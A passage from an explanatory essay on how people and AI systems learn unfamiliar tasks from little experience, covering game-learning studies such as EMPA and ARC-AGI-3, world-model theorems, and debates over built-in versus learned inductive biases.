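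The pupils who explained the circulation of the blood did something similar when they combined separate sentences with what they already knew. But they also retained some of what they had worked out, since they were tested at least a week later, although they could look back at the text. A model's written reasoning improves its current answer and is then lost unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. The closest equivalent to self-explanation is therefore to have a model reason about new material and then fine-tune it on the results, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

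It is less clear whether written reasoning gives models the preference for broad patterns that explaining seems to give people. Lampinen and colleagues asked for logical consequences, not for the reason behind a set of facts. A closer parallel to the robot experiment would train one copy of a model on its own explanations of some examples and another copy on its own descriptions of them, with the same amount of text for each. If the first copy found the subtler rule more often, that would suggest that the content of the explanations matters, not just the extra computation.

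Written reasoning can also make answers worse. According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Many Minds, Lombrozo co-wrote a preprint on tasks where chain-of-thought prompting reduces models' accuracy. Written reasoning can't easily make up for a mistake in perception either. A model that misjudges what someone in a picture can see will usually reason from the same mistake, which may be why training models to reason made little difference in Li and colleagues' tests.

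## Learning unfamiliar games, where several ingredients are tested together

A player who starts an unfamiliar game without instructions needs most of the ingredients at once. They have to pick out the objects, learn what each one does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The number of moves this takes is a simple measure of sample efficiency. Advice from an earlier player would help, as it did in the experiments on cultural learning, but in most of these tests players don't get any.

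A fair comparison between people and AI needs a game that is new to both. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI on games in which players must discover the rules, objects or goals, or in which these change during play. It rules out chess, Go and well-known Atari games, because an AI system may have trained on them or on winning strategies described online. It also proposes that the games be intuitive to ordinary people. This favours people, because a game feels intuitive when it matches what they already expect.

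### Taking away what people know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much those expectations help. In their game, a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and opens a door. The researchers changed how the game looked, and in one version how the ladders worked, but kept the goal and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people for each version and didn't tell them the goal.

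| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
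| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No useful visual clues at all | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

People took about 11 times as long without the visual clues, even though gravity and the controls worked normally. So many people gave up on this version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

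Recognising objects helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 reached the key first.

To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning system with a curiosity reward. The system needed millions of actions, but most of the changes didn't slow it down. Only the version in which similar things no longer looked alike did, taking nearly twice as long. The researchers attribute this to the network's design, which biases it towards treating similar-looking parts of an image alike.

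This check works less well for the decoys, which hid the real objects but also gave people many more things to investigate. A learner with no special interest in objects wouldn't waste time on decoys, so we can't tell from the system's steady performance which of the two effects slowed people down.

Dubey and colleagues suggest that the expectations that matter most are those that infants acquire first. The match is interesting, but the evidence comes from adults playing one game, and the knowledge that keys open doors is cultural. In another small game, people's expectations lowered their scores. All 30 players went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed hidden rewards along the way. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

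### EMPA, a program that infers the rules

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built expectations of this kind into a program called the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA). It plays simple games written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). Like the theories in Colas and colleagues' program, a VGDL description covers objects, collisions and how to win or lose.

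EMPA uses Bayes' rule to infer which description best fits its observations. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. EMPA initially gives them all equal probability, so its inductive bias comes from what the language can express. For example, objects can affect one another only by touching, and the same two kinds must always affect each other in the same way.

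Under these assumptions, a learner can work out a rule from a single touch. If a game has ten kinds of object, one of which is the player, nine touches are enough to learn what each of the others does to the player, unless an effect depends on something else, such as whether the player is carrying a key.

EMPA treats contacts between kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch each other as goals, because they have the highest expected information gain, and it makes long plans to bring them about. To plan, it runs its most probable set of rules as a simulation and searches for a good sequence of actions. Many of the games offer no reward until the player wins, so EMPA gives an imagined sequence credit for achieving a subgoal or getting closer to one.

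Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people and with Double DQN, a later version of the network that played Frostbite. Each of the 90 games showed objects only as coloured blocks. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

In the puzzle game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its efficiency was more than 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the others, so its efficiency was at most 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, less than a 1,500th of EMPA's.

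EMPA was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the games and less efficient in about a third. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79 games, though a factor of ten is a generous definition of a match. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Tsividis and colleagues don't consider Double DQN a serious theory of human learning, because it starts with no knowledge and is still moving mostly at random when people have already finished.

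Comparing EMPA with weakened versions of itself is more informative. When the researchers replaced its targeted exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in order before winning. Removing parts of its planning method also left it unable to win any levels in some games. EMPA therefore needed ways to find the right rules and use them, as well as knowledge of what kinds of rule to expect.

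EMPA's designers gave it a lot of help. They wrote its vocabulary by hand, including 14 ways objects can interact, such as destroying or teleporting one another. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in an image. The games were written in the same language as its theories, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work in a world that fitted its vocabulary less closely. They also suggest that a system could learn such biases, for example through meta-learning, instead of having them built in.

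### Reasoning models on the same kind of game

Language models have no hand-written list of game rules. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families on VGDL games and compared them with 32 people who had learned the games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games with nine levels per game. Five of the games were the same for everyone and the sixth differed between two groups, which makes seven different titles, although the paper counts them as 12 games.

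The models had to learn in context because their weights stayed fixed. At each step, a model received a text listing the objects' colours and positions. It could also read its own earlier reasoning. In the main tests, the instructions described how such games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules.

In one run without these hints, DeepSeek V3.2 didn't know which object it controlled, so it moved up and saw that the dark blue object had moved. It then planned a route to the other objects by distance. When a gold object later killed it, the model noted that gold might have meant treasure, but concluded that the object was dangerous and perhaps an enemy.

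The researchers counted how many steps each player took to win a level for the first time. They measured how far the spread of these counts was from people's on a logarithmic scale, where 0 would be a perfect match.

| | Distance from people's discovery times | Levels won |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 55% or less |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | below 0.49 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 59% |
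| Qwen 3.5 9B (the smallest model) | below 0.49 | 11% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% |

If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 means that step counts typically differed from people's by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 1.6 for EMPA and more than 20 for Double DQN.

However, the measure covers only the levels a player won, so a model that wins a few easy levels quickly can score very close to people. The smallest Qwen model came closer to people than EMPA did, but won only 11% of the levels.

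People won 75% of the levels, ten percentage points more than the best model. This comparison isn't entirely fair either. People had a minute for each level and then moved on whether or not they had won, whereas a model had to win twice in a row to advance. A model that got stuck apparently counted as failing every later level. A table in the appendix gives 87% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 76% for people, perhaps because it leaves out levels that the model never reached. But the models could think as long as they needed between moves, even in games where people had to react quickly.

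DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of the levels with reasoning, but 18% when the researchers switched reasoning off and left only past observations and actions in the conversation. The model still had the evidence about the rules, but could no longer work out in writing what it meant.

People also improved more once they had won a level. They took a median of 32 steps for each later win on the same level, compared with 34 for EMPA and medians of 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning path exactly, even after a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning. This happened mainly in the smaller Qwen models and almost never in the DeepSeek models, so it doesn't seem to be a general limit on learning in context.

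Botos and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity about ten times better than the reinforcement learners' activity did. But the accuracy of these predictions hardly depended on how much of the game's history a model had read. The researchers therefore think the models and brains are similar in how they represent the current state of the game, not in how they learn or plan.

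### ARC-AGI-3

Botos and colleagues used text that had already divided each scene into objects. A harder test would leave that division to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of games in which the player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

The designers restricted the games to what they call core knowledge: objects, basic geometry, simple physics and agents with goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided making them similar to existing games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. So the paper's claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

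The score for each level compares the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)².

The baseline is the number of actions taken by a mid-ranking player among the people who completed the level. A player who takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people do. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

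When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best score, as revised in April, was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model that matched people on only the first level of every five-level game would have scored 6.7%, so the models had barely started to learn the games.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model could get this score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games very well and failing others. Either way, models had gone from making almost no progress to learning many new games in about as few actions as people.

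### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

Astra scored 99.9% on the same set of games with a different harness, the software that controls what a model can see and remember at each step. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse more of its earlier work.

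OpenAI had pointed to this problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of one game, though no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

The gap between Astra's two scores therefore seems to come mostly from a difference in memory. It resembles Liu's finding that a chain of agents lost much of what it had learned when each could leave only a short note. People playing a game don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the human situation.

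Astra also scored 96.7% using the adapter with its reasoning set to "none", the lowest level, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW. That is well above its score with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. For this model, access to its earlier work apparently mattered more than long deliberation before each move. The models in Botos and colleagues' study, however, did much worse without reasoning.

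The harness also affects comparisons between models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Sol's score should therefore be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

A harness can raise a score in ways that have little to do with general learning. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built one using three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation worried that people would build their own solutions into the harness, and originally planned to publish official scores without one. The adapter's two features are useful for any long task, so that worry applies much less to them.

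OpenAI's Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is also strong evidence that it was learning from few actions. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with rules for how each game worked and its own shorthand. This is close to what EMPA does, but Astra wasn't limited to a vocabulary that someone had written for these games.

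A system that needs as little experience as a person can still use far more resources to learn from it. Running the system on the test's 55 games with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or more than $470 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### What models may have learned before the test

Practice on similar games could explain part of Astra's success. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers can generate huge numbers of puzzles like those in a benchmark and train a model on the solutions. It cites an earlier ARC test in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the test's colours without being told the code. For the new benchmark, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them different from the public ones, so memorised solutions are unlikely. But a model could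 still have learned from other games how to identify what it controls or test an unfamiliar object.

Dubey and colleagues showed that people bring such experience too. A new kind of game doesn't stay new, which is a problem for a test of learning. Ying and colleagues therefore suggest a continuing supply of new games, which designers could make by changing the rules of existing games or combining them. Language models could help write the games, and human players would check that people can learn them. AI GameStore, which Botos and colleagues list alongside ARC-AGI-3, is another 2026 benchmark of AI agents in interactive games.

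Ying and colleagues also want to measure more than the final score. Researchers could limit the number of attempts, study what a player chooses to explore and ask what it believes about the rules. Some games could change their rules partway through a session, which none of the games in Botos and colleagues' study did. Others could include a character who demonstrates what to do, to test learning from other people.

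Astra and the DeepSeek models show that training can produce working equivalents of several ingredients that EMPA's designers built in. The models picked out useful goals, formed beliefs about causes and used them to plan. They did this without a hand-written theory of games, so engineers don't have to supply these abilities in that form. But even when a model needs few actions to learn a new game, that count leaves out the enormous amounts of data from which it first learned these abilities.

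The results also don't show which biases explain the models' learning. Switching off written reasoning is a useful comparison, but it affects exploration, causal inference and planning at once. Researchers could instead give models the altered games that Dubey and colleagues gave to people. If decoys or misleading pictures slowed a model down as they did people, that would suggest it relied on similar expectations about objects. Otherwise, the model might be learning just as quickly in a different way.

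## Whether any ingredient is required for general agency

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in few actions without a hand-written theory of games. Whether a general agent could do without an ingredient depends on which of three claims people mean when they call it necessary. The built-in claim is that the ingredient must be present before learning starts. The presence claim is that every general agent must end up with it in some form, perhaps by learning it. The efficiency claim is only that a learner needs it to learn from as little experience as people do.

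The table applies the claims to object permanence.

| Claim | What it would mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | No system can become a general agent unless it starts out expecting hidden objects to persist | A general agent that learned this from experience |
| Presence | Every general agent expects hidden objects to persist | A general agent that doesn't |
| Efficiency | A learner that starts without this expectation needs more experience than a child | A learner that starts without it and needs no more |

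Most of the machine experiments in earlier sections measured efficiency. Without curiosity, Tinker and colleagues' robots needed about twice as much training, but they nearly caught up. This result supports the efficiency claim for curiosity and counts against the other two claims, at least in the robots' small world. Similarly, the DQN learned slowly, training on 924 hours of Frostbite, but later variants almost matched the human score.

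Researchers still cite slow learning as a reason to build ingredients in. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats poor data efficiency, along with weak systematic generalisation, as a sign that AI needs better inductive biases. This may be good engineering advice, but a system that learns slowly can still learn. Slowness becomes a barrier only when more experience is unavailable or too dangerous to collect. For example, a robot can't learn to avoid cliffs by repeatedly falling off them.

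### Causal models and changed circumstances

The most rigorous arguments for the presence claim are mathematical. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent that copes well when circumstances change must have learned a causal model.

Richens and Everitt considered an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment, possibly on something the agent can't see, and tells the agent what has changed but gives it no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent still makes the best decision after every such change, an observer can work out from its decisions alone how everything that affects its score is causally connected, and with what probabilities.

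The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a forecaster earns a point for each correct forecast of "storm" or "no storm", and that a storm follows 70% of the time when air pressure falls. Suppose also that someone who can control the weather lowers the pressure with probability q and otherwise prevents the storm directly. The chance of a storm is then 0.7q, so the forecaster should say "storm" only if q is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. An observer who sees the forecaster switch at 0.71 can reverse the calculation to recover the 70%. Similar tests can show that something isn't a cause. If the forecaster always switches at the same point whether someone has pushed the barometer's needle up or down, the needle has no effect on storms.

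Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also considered agents whose average score falls short of the best possible by up to δ. When δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causes.

For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment with random decisions, so to judge the patients' risks well, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

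The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision can't affect the environment. A forecast meets the second condition, but most of a robot's actions do not. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to such cases. They also point out that needing a causal model doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn one. If its training data show only that two things occur together, it usually can't tell which causes the other, however much data it has. It would need to experiment, see someone else's interventions or start with suitable assumptions.

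### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because an agent can keep checking the world instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues tried to settle the question for agents that pursue goals over many steps in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe which one it is in. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

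A goal can require the agent to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its chain. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer, and should choose whichever is more likely to work. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

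To find out what such an agent knows, an observer offers it alternatives that depend on one probability. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to press the button ten times and aim for either at most r openings or more than r. Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it chose.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better option |
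|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The best agent switches between 6 and 7. An observer who knows nothing about the door can conclude from this that the button works about 65% to 74% of the time. More presses would narrow the range.

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

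|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with ten presses has a depth of 21, because each press and each result counts as a subgoal and the first move adds one more. With δ at 0.1, the error for the door is at most 15 percentage points. A thousand presses, or a depth of 2,001, lowers that limit to 1.5 points. At that depth, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one would reveal the probability to within 4.6 points.

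Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

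### Agents that don't need a full model

The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next step. To open the door with one press, such an agent has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not how likely. It would make the same choice whether the buttons worked 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, give no useful bound on any single probability.

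Agents can also be ignorant of rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the error the formula allows at depth 2,001 is about as large as the event's probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's requirements.

A specialist also needs less knowledge. The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain* considers an agent that perfectly maximises one reward. If its environment has S states and A actions, its choices contain S × log₂(A) bits of information about that environment, because in each state it must pick the right one of A actions. For an environment the size of the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, which is described by 2,000 probabilities, that is about 46 bits. Specifying those probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits. The 2025 theorem's result therefore depends in large part on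 the variety of the agent's goals.

Most real agents fall between these cases, because they are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that always makes the same choice in the same state for a given goal can't keep to any fixed failure rate at every depth. If an agent manages a step 90% as often as the best agent, it succeeds only about 0.5% as often when it has to repeat that step 50 times. So for agents like this, we can't hold δ fixed and increase n indefinitely to conclude that their models must be almost perfect.

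Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may predict exactly what happens when it logs in, which every purchase depends on, and be completely wrong about pages it never uses. On this view, a general agent needs an accurate model of the steps its plans rely on, but not of the whole world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided that δ is below one half. The goals in the proof are unusual because they set no time limit. After its first move, an agent could achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random, so it only has to know which option is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. It can also fail if goals refer only to what an agent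 observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing needs no knowledge of the world to achieve them.

This makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests. Choosing correctly between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" is close to betting on how often the door opens, so an agent that does so reliably must have information about the odds. Richens and colleagues think that more ordinary sets of tasks would also work, but they haven't identified which everyday abilities would be enough.

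### Why this doesn't show that models must be built in

The theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, however its developers designed or trained it. They apply equally to a network that started with a model and to one that started with random weights and learned everything from experience. They therefore support the presence claim but not the built-in claim.

They establish presence only in a weak sense. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the 2024 theorem doesn't establish how, or whether, the causal model is represented inside the agent. For example, an observer could calculate the probabilities from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history, although nothing in the table makes predictions. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

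The theorems also don't specifically support the models that psychologists have in mind. A model of how one state follows another doesn't have to divide the world into objects, other people's goals or reusable parts. *Math for AI safety* treats it as an open question whether we can always translate concepts between two models that make identical predictions. The results also differ on whether an agent needs causal knowledge. The 2024 theorem requires it, but Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. If a light and a buzzer always come on together, the agent can predict both. It needs to know which one controls the other only if someone might disconnect one of them.

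Richens and colleagues recommend building agents with explicit world models. They reason that agents have to learn a model anyway, and that explicit models have advantages such as needing less data, being easier to interpret and making planning easier. The first advantage concerns efficiency, and none of them implies that an agent without an explicit model must fail. Networks can also learn physical knowledge from video instead of having it built in, as Aw and colleagues' model did.

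### A proposal for machines that learn by themselves

Dupoux and colleagues focus more on how a system learns than on what it knows. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", meaning that engineers do the learning for them. People collect and filter the data, choose the rewards, decide the order of training and build a new model when the old one no longer fits. Dupoux and colleagues think this makes AI unreliable in the real world, and more training data alone can't solve the problem because the world keeps changing and always contains cases that the data missed.

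They divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observing. For example, six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. In AI, System A corresponds to networks that learn to predict missing parts of text, images or video. These networks can learn abstract descriptions from huge amounts of data, but they can't choose which data to learn from, and they have trouble telling causes from correlations.

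System B learns by acting. Children learn to walk mostly through trial and error, and they roll and crawl first without copying how adults move. Reinforcement learning is the machine equivalent. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a clear reward.

Systems that learn by observation and systems that learn by reinforcement could make up for each other's weaknesses. A network that has learned by observation can give a reinforcement learner a compact description of a game's screen, so that it doesn't have to learn from raw pixels. Dupoux and colleagues cite CURL, which learned Atari games this way and performed as well as a system that received hand-coded descriptions.

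System M is a controller that would decide when to watch, when to act and which experiences to learn from, which engineers decide now. The researchers propose an outer loop, modelled on evolution, to improve the controller and the starting states of the other two systems, so that they don't have to write all of System M by hand. An inner loop would correspond to one lifetime of learning. MAML has the same two-loop structure on a much smaller scale.

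Their case for autonomous learning is a version of the presence claim, since they call such learning essential for AI that has to be reliable in the real world. They argue for combining Systems A and B more on grounds of efficiency, because System A mainly helps by making System B's learning manageable.

"Essentially nothing" also leaves out that current models can adapt by using their context and saved notes, and that developers can retrain them on data from their use.

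These methods cover only part of what Dupoux and colleagues want. Contexts fill up, and notes can leave out important details. Retraining changes the weights, but people still decide what the model should learn from, which Dupoux and colleagues object to. These limits may not matter for a task that fits within a model's context. They matter more for an agent that works for years in a changing environment and has to improve at skills that are hard to put into notes, such as walking.

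### The case for general-purpose learning

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly put their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them, chiefly search and learning.

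This history is good evidence against the built-in claim as a guide for engineers, but it is not evidence against the presence claim, since Sutton expects a good learner to discover what it needs to know. It also provides little evidence about efficiency, because a chess program can use extra computing power to play millions of games against itself, while more computing power would not give a child more conversations to learn from.

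Sutton isn't defending today's language models either. In a 2025 interview quoted in *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), he said, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer. Sutton pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

Rothschild disagrees about how much this matters. He argues that almost all recent successes in AI depend on some form of supervised learning, because researchers found ways to get the right answers without a human teacher. The right answer is the next word of the text for a language model, and it was the next frame for the network that learned physics from children's video. Game-playing systems have to calculate their own targets as they learn, which takes more work. Rothschild suggests that similar ways of turning problems into supervised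 ones may exist in nature.

Rothschild takes this as support for a modest associationism, the view that people learn largely by gradually adjusting associations to reduce errors. A simple example is Rescorla and Wagner's model, which can't explain backwards blocking. Opponents of associationism once thought that such failures were unavoidable. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks couldn't explain structured thought or learning from one example. Language models now do a good deal of both, so the claim was wrong, at least about what networks can achieve.

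Rothschild asks what AI would imply about human learning if it were a good model of it, but leaves open whether it is. He also accepts that deep networks depend on far more elaborate designs than earlier associationists imagined, and that they train on vastly more data than a person encounters. Their success therefore shows how much can be learned through error correction with enough data, but it can't explain how children learn from so much less.

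### Whether one set of biases suits every task

If researchers wanted to build in better biases, they would need to know whether the same ones help with everything. The transformer is now the standard design for language, images and speech, so some researchers think its biases suit almost any real-world data.

Teney and colleagues tested this by changing a small part of the transformer. A transformer applies fixed curves between its simpler calculations, and these curves determine how strongly it responds to its inputs. They let a network learn the shape of the curves for one task, then froze the curves and used them in new networks trained from scratch, on the same task or a different one. Any difference from a standard transformer had to come from the new curves.

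The change helped a lot on simple algorithmic tasks. Networks with curves tuned for adding four-digit numbers learned to add two to three times faster, and those with curves tuned for nested arithmetic improved by a similar amount. On some tasks, the results also depended much less on the random starting weights. But the benefits rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks unless the tasks were very similar, such as adding numbers written forwards and adding numbers written backwards. Otherwise, curves tuned for one task often made a network worse than a standard transformer at another.

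The improvements with English text and computer code were small but transferred much better. The standard design seems close to a good compromise for language but a poor fit for arithmetic.

These results support the efficiency claim, with some reservations. Teney and colleagues measured speed in training steps, not the number of different examples a learner needs. Some of the new biases also came from extra data. To help networks copy sequences longer than those they were trained on, the researchers fitted the weights on sequences of up to ten symbols but tuned the curves on sequences of up to 15.

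The experiments don't rule out a general agent with one design. The researchers didn't try to tune one set of curves for many algorithmic tasks at once, and they leave open whether the conflict between tasks is unavoidable. An agent can also get around a poor bias. For example, a language model that adds unreliably can write a short program to do the sum.

### What current agents show

The claim that an ingredient must be built in is the easiest of the three to test, because a single general agent that had learned the ingredient instead would refute it. GPT-6 Astra comes closest so far, because it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and text worlds on its own.

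This is not a refutation, because Astra may have practised on similar problems, and its score on the ARC games depended heavily on the software that stored its history. General agency excludes preparation for a particular task, and it isn't obvious whether a memory system designed for long tasks counts as such preparation. A memory system that works for any long task seems acceptable, but one designed for a particular kind of game would not be.

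The tasks were also shorter than most human projects, and each had a definite goal and a designer who knew the solution. Success on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on longer ones, because small chances of failure add up, as they do in behavioural cloning. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could do far better, so a test of long autonomous work should record recoveries as well as successes. It should also record how often a person stepped in, since an agent that finishes a long project with regular help hasn't shown that it can finish one alone.

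To test the presence claim, researchers would have to look for an ingredient that a capable agent lacks. GPT 5.3 scored close to chance on mental rotation but answered every mathematics question correctly. If Astra had the same weakness, mental rotation wouldn't be necessary for learning the games it mastered. The same method would also work for object permanence or for judging what other people can see, if researchers tested one model on both the ingredient and a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.
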